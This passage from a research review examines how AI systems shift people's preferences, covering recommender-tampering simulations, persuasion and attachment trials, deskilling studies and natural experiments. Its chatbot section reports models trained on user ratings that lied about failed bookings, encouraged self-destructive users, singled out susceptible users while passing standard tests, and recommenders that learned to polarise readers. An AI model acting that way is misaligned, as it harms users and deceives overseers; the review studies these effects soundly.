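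Simple learning algorithms passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the score was unchanged. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed without population-based training in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its action at each step usually matched its previous action, so cooperation seemed to raise the score immediately.

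They then simulated a news site, much like the one on which Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, and it also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when accuracy was lower, so a test on a weak recommender could have been reassuring. Both simulations assume that users come to like what they see, so this experiment is evidence only about training methods.

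As a remedy, they rotated the learners between copies of the world, so that if one learner changed its surroundings, another would get the benefit. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the small tests, with some exceptions, but did not work on the news site.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments. An impact measure that penalizes changes to people's preferences gives the system an incentive to preserve them.

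### Polarising a simulated reader

Krueger's recommenders shifted their users without any visible plan. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender that plans ahead would learn a strategy for changing people. Their recommender shows a reader 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing right-wing articles raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%.

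After training on five such readers, the recommender had learned a routine for the left-wing ones. In the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of reader. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, which the reader rarely clicked on. After that, it showed left-wing articles, which the reader now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers but did not use the routine on the centrist, whom it had no way to polarise. It used the same routine on readers who were not in its training set.

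The simulation doesn't measure how the reader feels about any of this, but we can estimate how often she clicks. Suppose it takes eight right-wing articles (an invented figure) to bring her to the limit. She clicks on about 0.8 of those eight and 16.5 of the remaining 22, or 17.3 in all. If the recommender had shown her only left-wing articles, she would have clicked on 12.

In the experiment, the gain was much less clear. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most popular source earned about as much reward as the polarising strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a much less manipulative one was about as good. However, they had chosen a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, and the methods used on large platforms have no such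 guarantee. They based the polarising effect on field research in which seeing opposing views sometimes hardened people's own, but they simplified it heavily and made it the only thing in the simulation that changes readers' opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on readers' preferences. This definition separates planned influence from the side effects of good service. Researchers can test for it directly in a simulation, but not on real readers, because they can't turn off the effect of recommendations on real readers' preferences.

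They also question the proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts. If a reader becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the model will be out of date and the recommender will still not show her political news. To avoid this, the designer needs to know how her preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

### Penalising preference shifts

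In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how recommender systems change users' preferences. Their experiment comes closest to a full impact measure for such changes, with a baseline, a deviation measure and a penalty.

Carroll and colleagues listed a few changes in a user's preferences that they were willing to trust, called these "safe shifts", and penalised departures from them, without trying to say which changes are good. Under one definition, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, while under the other they change as they would if the recommender picked items at random. The researchers would have liked to use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such person exists, they used random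 recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

The deviation measure is

D = Σ E[x · u − x · u_safe]

Here x is the item the user chooses at each step, u is her actual preferences, and u_safe is the preferences she would have had on the safe course. The product x · u is her engagement with the item, or how much she gets out of it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that she now gives a conspiracy film 8 points but would have given it 2 with her original tastes. Choosing the film adds 6 to D. A cooking video that she would enjoy equally with either set of preferences adds nothing, even if her taste in films has changed completely. The penalty therefore depends on whether the recommender takes advantage of the change.

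When all the weights are equal, the recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the same items, from the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have become with random recommendations. This is close to Pettigrew's idea of giving weight to several of a person's selves, except that one of these selves is imaginary.

Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. They gradually adopt the tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, so someone who expects football comes to like football. Users whose preferences lie in two regions of the circle choose more predictably, which lets a recommender serve them better. Carroll and colleagues added these regions to give the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences.

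The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, with a far-sighted one that planned ahead. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, and the totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | Judged by her actual preferences | By her initial ones | By her preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
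| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved nearly all users to the same part of the circle. It had the highest engagement of the four, but those users would originally have got nothing out of what it was showing them. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe courses.

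The penalty cut the far-sighted recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree, especially as the short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 with no penalty. The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which confirms that the training worked, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total. The rise would show that the users were better off only if the total were a good measure of their welfare, which is the point in dispute.

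The experiment also does not show how much good influence the penalty would block. In the simulated world, no direction on the circle is wiser than another, so no user can learn anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. It would penalise a feed that led the student to philosophy if random videos would not have led her there and her old self would have been bored by it.

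### How much depends on the user model

The scores in the table come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and evaluated with exact knowledge of how those users work. A real platform has records only of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a neural network that had to learn about the users from records of 7,500 short sessions.

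The network can't infer preferences from choices without an assumption about how the two are related, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people are more likely to choose an item the more they would engage with it, and specified by how much. When they deliberately gave the network a somewhat wrong version of this rule, it still estimated preferences almost as well as a method built with knowledge of how the users worked. The wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform could notice.

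They then trained recommenders on the network's imitation of the users and scored them in two ways.

| Recommender trained on the imitation | Total according to the network | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two recommenders correctly, and the penalty worked nearly as well as before. But the network rated the manipulative recommender at more than twice its true score, while rating the harmless one accurately. Its ratings were good enough to choose the better of the two, but a platform that required a minimum score of 5 for release would have approved the manipulative one.

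The simulated users had true preferences that the researchers could look up. The experiment shows that a far-sighted recommender can have an incentive to change people's preferences, and that a penalty can change what it does. It can't show that real preferences change the way the simulated ones did, because Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule for those changes from a theory in economics. They expect real people to be more complicated, partly because beliefs about the world also shape what people want, and they doubt that a "preference" inferred from momentary choices captures anything lasting. For example, the student's clicks might reveal that she enjoys arguments about meat long before she has decided what she thinks of them.

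### Chatbots and susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues moved from recommenders to chatbots. They took language models that had already had safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

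Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted support for something self-destructive, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and left out the drawbacks of a risky choice. Williams and colleagues then changed most of the users in the personal conversations so that they gave bad advice low ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful answers only to them.

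This is a problem for any impact measure that averages over users. Suppose a chatbot with 1,000 users moves 20 of them by 50 points on a 100-point scale and leaves the rest alone (invented numbers). The average change is one point, which looks like noise. The measure would have to calculate the penalty for each user separately, and the chatbot would have to be tested on the kind of user it had learned to exploit. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible.

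The experiment also shows that a penalty on preference change can miss changes in motivation. In the personal conversations, the users already wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot's encouragement did not change that wish. Encouragement may still change motivation in such a case, because someone who had held back might now act. The users who asked for advice were undecided, so the chatbot plausibly changed what they preferred as well as what they did.

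Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which penalised influence itself. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of making them. If a designer penalises only the manipulation she can recognise, the system may do more of the manipulation she misses.

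The researchers did not use real users, which they argue would have been costly and possibly unethical. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because its users had a good experience after taking the harmful option and then rated the chatbot more highly. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training over as many as ten turns was unstable. The experiments therefore did not test persuasion that is too slow to detect in a one-minute comparison.

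Penalties on a language model's influence over its users still seem to be largely untested. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests a related penalty on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. It compares how a model rates the same content when the user claims to like it and when the user claims to dislike it. A stronger penalty narrows the gap between the two ratings without closing it. But this gap measures how much the user influences the model, so a chatbot that ignores a user's opinion when rating her essay could still strongly influence her views.

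### Simulated users who change by themselves

Language models now often play the users in such experiments, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work that finds promise in training models on these simulated users. Unlike users represented as points on a circle, they can hold a conversation, but they are harder to trust because nobody wrote down the rules by which they change.

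*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes one way this goes wrong. A researcher gives two simulated users the same short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and has each talk to a different assistant. The two users can become different people during the conversations. If one reports being more satisfied, his assistant may have been more helpful, or he may have become someone who is easier to please. The paper tests for this by asking the simulated users about traits that no conversation should alter, such as race. In several major families of models, the answers differed depending on which assistant the user had talked to. Giving the users a fuller description at the start reduced the problem.

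In an experiment on influence, this drift looks the same as the effect under study. If a philosophy lesson prompts the language model to play a more bookish student, and bookish students in its training data eat less meat, the experimenter will record that the lesson persuaded the student to eat less meat. An impact measure would then penalise the assistant for persuasion, when in fact the model had started playing a different student.

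Asking the simulated student about herself may not reveal the switch. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models correctly reported that they were supposed to be neutral on a trait, but the trait still affected unrelated choices. Telling the models to apply each trait only to its own subject reduced this spillover in all eight models tested over ten-turn conversations, but only three kept it very small at every measured turn while still playing their assigned role.

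Longer conversations can make matters worse. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines simulators that take a label for the conversation as a whole, for instance that the user ends up satisfied. Researchers may build such a simulator from conversations with one assistant and use it to judge another. If the two assistants differ enough at every turn, the variance of the estimate is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1

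where T is the number of turns and η (eta) is the smallest mismatch at any turn. With η at 0.1, this is about 1.6 after 10 turns and about 116 after 50. An assistant trained under an impact penalty is meant to behave differently from the one that produced the records, so the better the penalty works, the less those records may reveal about its effect on people.

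## Randomised experiments on people

Researchers who study real people don't have to invent the rules by which a student changes her mind. They can randomly assign some people to use an AI and others, the control group, to do something else. In a large enough trial, a difference between the groups' averages is probably an effect of the AI. The control group is also a baseline that researchers can observe, because its members go through the same weeks without that AI.

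### Writing assistants that lean one way

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

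Some of this was convenience, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But the assistants also changed people's opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which is small by the usual conventions. The task took about six minutes, and nobody measured whether the shift lasted.

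Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people who have already stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An impact measure that used people's memories of their old opinions as a baseline could therefore miss part of the change.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues avoid this problem in two newer experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those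 who wrote without an assistant. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than getting them as suggestions while writing.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, weeks before the writing task. The views of people with a biased assistant shifted towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These experiments, too, measured only short-term effects.

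Opinions on such topics may be easier to change than deeper attitudes. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in co-writing, cites earlier research in which implicit biases were hard to change for long. It also cites a separate co-writing experiment in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones.

To detect the shift, an impact measure would have needed the user's opinion on her essay topic, although the assistant's task was only to help her write the essay. The best available baseline was her opinion weeks earlier, compared with the control group in case opinions were changing anyway. Records of accepted suggestions would have missed the shift in people who accepted none. A penalty on the content of the arguments would have treated the list and the suggestions alike, even though the suggestions changed people's opinions more. Asking users whether the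 assistant had influenced them would have been no better, because most said it had not.

### Deliberate persuasion

The assistants persuaded people in the course of another task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead told AI systems to persuade people as well as they could. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

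The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI beat all of these groups on average.

| Compared with | Extra shift with AI (points out of 100) | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| A non-political chat | 12.9 | Straight afterwards |
| An ordinary survey participant | 8.2 | Straight afterwards |
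| A professional canvasser | 5.9 | Straight afterwards |
| An elite debater | 4.6 | Straight afterwards |
| A non-political chat | 1.9 | 5–10 months later |
| Human persuaders | 1.5 | 5–10 months later |

The size of the AI's impact depends heavily on the baseline and the delay. The effect was almost three times as large measured against a neutral chat as against a skilled debater. Most of the 12.9 points would disappear from the penalty if a designer allowed an AI as much influence as a good human advocate has, or, under any baseline, if she waited ten months before measuring. Yet 1.9 points could still matter if an AI talks to millions of voters, and the effect might never fade for people who discuss politics with a chatbot every week.

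The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

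A designer could somewhat limit an AI's persuasive power by restricting the length and speed of its messages, which are easy to observe, without measuring anyone's mental state. But the limit would apply equally to true and false claims. It would also shorten the philosophy lesson, which also persuades by supplying information.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after discussing the charity with the AI, with a professional canvasser or with nobody. The AI raised average donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later. The conversations may have motivated people on the day while barely changing how much they valued the charity, though a small bonus is a crude test of what people value. An impact measure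 applied only after several months would have recorded no impact, even though participants had already donated more.

### Attachment to a chatbot

A chatbot can also change how much someone wants to talk to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a language model behaved like a friend to its users. They added a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity to make it warmer, or subtracted it to make it colder. They made five versions, ranging from formal and distant to openly affectionate, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a survey a month later.

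At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the distant ones more than they had at first. But the gap in attachment widened. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and this sadness grew faster than among users of the distant versions. They also rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points, after adjusting for their answers at the start.

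Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking and wanting, which resembles the gap between what the smoker prefers and what moves her to act. The month of use did not detectably improve emotional or social health. People who discussed personal problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, perhaps because the political conversations were beneficial.

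Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and people liked the warmest version less. The size of the change in the AI's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in its users. A penalty for departing from the chatbot's normal manner would be largest for the warmest version, although a milder version made people more attached. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the version with the greatest effect.

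Users' enjoyment of the warm versions fell while their attachment grew, so an impact measure based on how much they enjoyed each conversation would have recorded the wrong trend. The measure would have had to include users' answers about sadness at parting and plans for future use, collected repeatedly over weeks. A single session had no detectable effect on those plans a month later. Harms's one-minute comparison would probably miss such a gradual change.

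The baseline for the warm versions' figures is colder chatbots, so the figures don't measure how people would have fared without any chatbot. The comparison between a month of use and a single session comes closer to measuring that, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between those two studies. This makes their finding that people were twice as likely to say goodbye to the AI after a month weaker evidence.

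### Changing the feed

Before the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), covers more than 20,000 users on each platform. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. Their political attitudes, knowledge and dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

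In contrast to this null result, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that ranking on X did affect some political opinions, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched the other way did not move back. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

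If the same thing happens elsewhere, a company can't test its algorithm's influence just by switching it off for some users. The algorithm may already have changed whom users follow and what they believe, and those changes would remain in both groups. An impact measure would need a baseline from before the algorithm first affected a user, which nobody has for someone who has used the platform since she was fourteen.

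In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change. They built a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer if they saw fewer hostile posts and colder if they saw more. The shift was in how people felt about others, so a measure of their opinions on policy could have missed it.

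All three trials changed some people's feeds while most of the people around them kept the old ones. Changing everyone's feed could have different effects, because politicians and newspapers would adapt and friends would influence one another. The control group can't serve as a baseline for such a change, because its members live in the same society as everyone else.

### Learning with and without help

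In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI in the same session. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

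Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these patterns, so more careful learners may have asked better questions, and the groups are tiny. But an impact measure based only on the AI's code would have scored the AI's impact similarly for the people who learned the most and for some of those who learned little.

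Larger trials point in the same direction. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let one group use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the group that had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, and the control group solved 74%. However, the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems. The AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed before anyone used it.

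A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, used a pretest without AI to fix this. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping was a sign of low motivation as well as low ability. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the better-controlled second experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI reduced ability is stronger than the evidence that it reduced persistence, but both come from a session of about 15 minutes.

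AI can also improve learning when designers build it to teach. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class based on group problem-solving. The designers had instructed the tutor to reveal solutions one step at a time. On tests straight after the lessons, the typical student had learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 weakened high school students' later unaided performance in maths. In that trial, a version that guided students partly prevented the harm.

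To detect the harm in these trials, an impact measure would have had to test what people could do without the AI. People in the fraction trials solved more problems than the control group while they had help, so a measure taken during practice would have recorded a gain in capability. Measures of human power can have the same flaw. Turner's non-obstruction compares how well a person does with the AI on and with it off from the start, but the harm in these trials appears when the AI is on for a while and then unavailable. If people will always have the AI, losing the skill may matter little, unless they need the skill to check the AI's work.

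The baseline should be the practice a person would have had without AI. For the fraction problems, that was solving them alone. For the physics students, it was a good class, which makes the tutor's result more impressive. The delay before testing should probably be months, because people may lose a new skill in that time, with or without AI. Of the trials above that measured skill directly, those by Shen and Tamkin, by Liu, and by Kestin all tested people shortly after practice.

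### The average and the individual

All these trials estimate average effects, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the same conversation. An average can hide very different changes, as with the chatbot that changed only 20 of its 1,000 users. In this invented example, an assistant talks to 100 people about a policy, and each case compares their later support with what it would have been without the conversation.

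| What the assistant does | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone up by 3 points | 3 | 3 |
| Moves 10 people up by 30 points | 3 | 3 |
| Moves 55 people up by 30 points and 45 down by 30 | 3 | 30 |

Researchers might be able to tell from the spread of answers in a trial that something more dramatic had happened in the last case. They couldn't tell whose answers had changed, because they never see how each person would have answered in the other group.

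Kirk and colleagues tried to study effects on individuals by following each person's ratings over the month. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the AI more while liking it less. But this group included users of the cold versions, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that warmth caused it in anyone. The random comparison shows only how many extra cases there were. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, the researchers would expect about one more case than among 11 people who had neither exposure, but nobody can tell which person that would be.

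A company deciding how warm to make its chatbot can compare average outcomes for the whole population and choose the version that does least harm, so it may not need to predict the effect on each user. An impact penalty on a single action does need that kind of prediction, such as how a particular message will change a particular student. If the AI uses the average effect instead, it will penalise a kind remark to a contented user as heavily as the same remark to someone who is becoming dependent on the AI.

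Information about the user can narrow the prediction. In the persuasion trials, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable, partly because the favourable group had less room to move. An assistant could use such results to forecast a larger change in a user who opposes a proposal, but the forecast would still be an average for people who resemble her in the ways the researchers recorded. Matching on more details makes the group more like her but also smaller, until it contains only her and leaves no control group.

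Researchers can sometimes get round this by running a trial within one person. A chatbot could choose at random each day whether to be warm or formal, and compare the user's mood on the two kinds of day. This works best for effects that wear off by the next morning. It wouldn't work for an irreversible change like the philosophy lesson. An AI that repeatedly varied its behaviour to learn what changes the user would also be learning how to influence her.

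## Natural experiments and records of everyday use

Some effects on people take years to appear or depend on a whole community changing together, so randomised trials can easily miss them. Researchers study these effects by looking for places that a technology happened to reach at different times, or by examining records of what people did with it. Both methods need a substitute for the control group.

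### Soap operas and family size

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied whether television helped shrink Brazilian families. Their earlier working paper of the same name (2008) gives the background. The number of children a Brazilian woman could expect to have fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never had a policy of population control, and for a time advertising contraceptives was even illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most Brazilians, of every class, watched the evening soap opera, or novela, on the Globo network. Families in these novelas were unusually small. In 115 of them, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had one.

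La Ferrara and colleagues used the dates when Globo's signal reached different parts of the country, rather than comparing women who watched novelas with women who didn't, because the two groups probably differed in other ways. After adjusting for lasting differences between areas, they could use areas still waiting for the signal to estimate what would have happened without it.

This baseline works only if Globo did not go first to places where families were already shrinking. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes such a pattern less likely. The working paper also found no relation between Globo's presence in an area and the area's earlier birth rate, or earlier changes in that rate. The result passed placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, such as in the years before the signal arrived.

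Where women could receive Globo, their probability of giving birth in a given year was 0.5 percentage points lower, or 5% of the average. *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports this figure from the published paper and attributes about 7% of the overall decline in fertility to television. The effect was about as large as that of 1.6 extra years of schooling and was strongest among poorer women. In the working paper, whose estimates were slightly higher, Globo had no detectable effect on women under 25 but lowered the probability of a birth by 8% at ages 25–34 and by 11% at ages 35–44, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

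Two other findings suggest that the novelas themselves had an effect, not just television in general. Parents who could receive Globo were more likely to name a child after a main character in that year's novelas. A rival network, SBT, had no significant effect on births. It imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians generally didn't see as realistic portrayals of their own lives. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because their method can't fully separate the effect of the programmes from that of television itself.

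A penalty based on incentives or intent might well have missed this effect, because the military government promoted Globo to build a national identity and was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. A penalty based on births would have detected the effect but not what had changed in the women, and the census had no questions about attitudes. Some women may have come to want fewer children, and others may have learned that small families were normal elsewhere, or felt more able to act on a wish they already had.

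### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) did measure attitudes, using interviews with the same people in India in each of three years. The interviews covered 2,700 households in 180 villages. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the survey, so Jensen and Oster could compare each woman's answers before and after it arrived, and use the other villages to estimate what was changing anyway. After cable arrived, women found it less acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, were less likely to prefer sons and reported more autonomy. Fertility fell, and more girls seemed to be enrolling in school. Much of this happened within a year.

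In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results, but they found no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. They also disputed how Jensen and Oster had measured attitudes to violence. Interviewers had asked whether each of six reasons, such as neglecting the children or cooking badly, would justify beating a wife. Jensen and Oster's paper misdescribed one of these reasons as the wife's family not giving the expected money or jewellery, when the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money.

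The estimated effect of cable depends on how the answers are scored:

| Measure | Change after cable arrived | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the six reasons a woman accepts | −0.16 | Yes |
| Same, without the misdescribed question | −0.11 | Only marginally |
| Whether she rejects all six | Practically none | No |

A woman who used to accept four reasons for violence and now accepts three has changed by the first measure but not by the last. A designer who measured only complete rejection of violence would conclude that cable had no impact. Choosing a deviation measure for an AI involves the same problem, with gridworld states in place of people's answers.

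Iversen and Palmer-Jones also point out that 21 villages is a very small sample. With so little data, a study will usually miss a modest effect, and a significant result is more likely to be a fluke. The speed of the change made them suspect that something else had changed in those villages at about the same time.

Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, had criticised an earlier version of their reanalysis in Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?* He thought that removing the question with one of the clearest effects and then reporting a weaker result was close to data mining. He also counted 54 tests on subgroups, some of which would look significant by chance. Jensen and Oster replied that the effect lost significance in only one of the 18 ways they had found to construct the index.

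Özler's complaint is fair about the index, and the overall shift in attitudes seems reasonably robust. The split by schooling is harder to dismiss. In the published reanalysis it is a single, simple comparison, which implies that women with some education accepted 0.32 fewer reasons, while women with none accepted only about 0.06 fewer. The small number of villages remains a problem for both sides.

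### Changes that people welcome

Many people would be glad that cable led women to accept fewer reasons for a beating, but a penalty on the size of the change would be the same if it had led them to accept more. The fall in births is more contentious. The generals who wanted to populate the borders might have called it a loss, while a mother who could now afford to keep two children in school might have called it a gain. If a regulator had penalised Globo for its effect on births, it would have had to penalise 1.6 years of schooling equally for the same effect.

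Someone who welcomes the fall in births can still object to how it came about. Novelas in which hardly any woman had two children gave a false picture of Brazil, and viewers had not asked anyone to change their plans. La Ferrara and colleagues consider whether governments could use such programmes deliberately, and cite a radio soap opera in Rwanda that carried messages of tolerance between groups. An AI that wrote novelas to promote smaller families would intend the change more clearly than Globo's writers did, but births might fall by the same amount.

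### Doctors working without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies of what happens to a professional skill after months of working with AI. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced a system which highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen, and it examines only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

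That is about a fifth fewer patients with a detected adenoma, and the doctors were experienced. Unlike the trials of coding and fractions, this study covers months of real work. But its baseline is weaker, because it compares the centres with their own past. It has no comparison group of similar doctors who never had the system, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

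The figures also can't show whether the doctors had become less skilled or less attentive. Someone used to a system that marks growths may look less carefully when it is off, even if she could still recognise every growth in a test. A missed adenoma has the same result for the patient in either case, but an impact measure might treat the two losses differently, since lost skill may need retraining and lost attention perhaps only a reminder.

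### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Records of everyday use can cover far more people than a survey or a clinic. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

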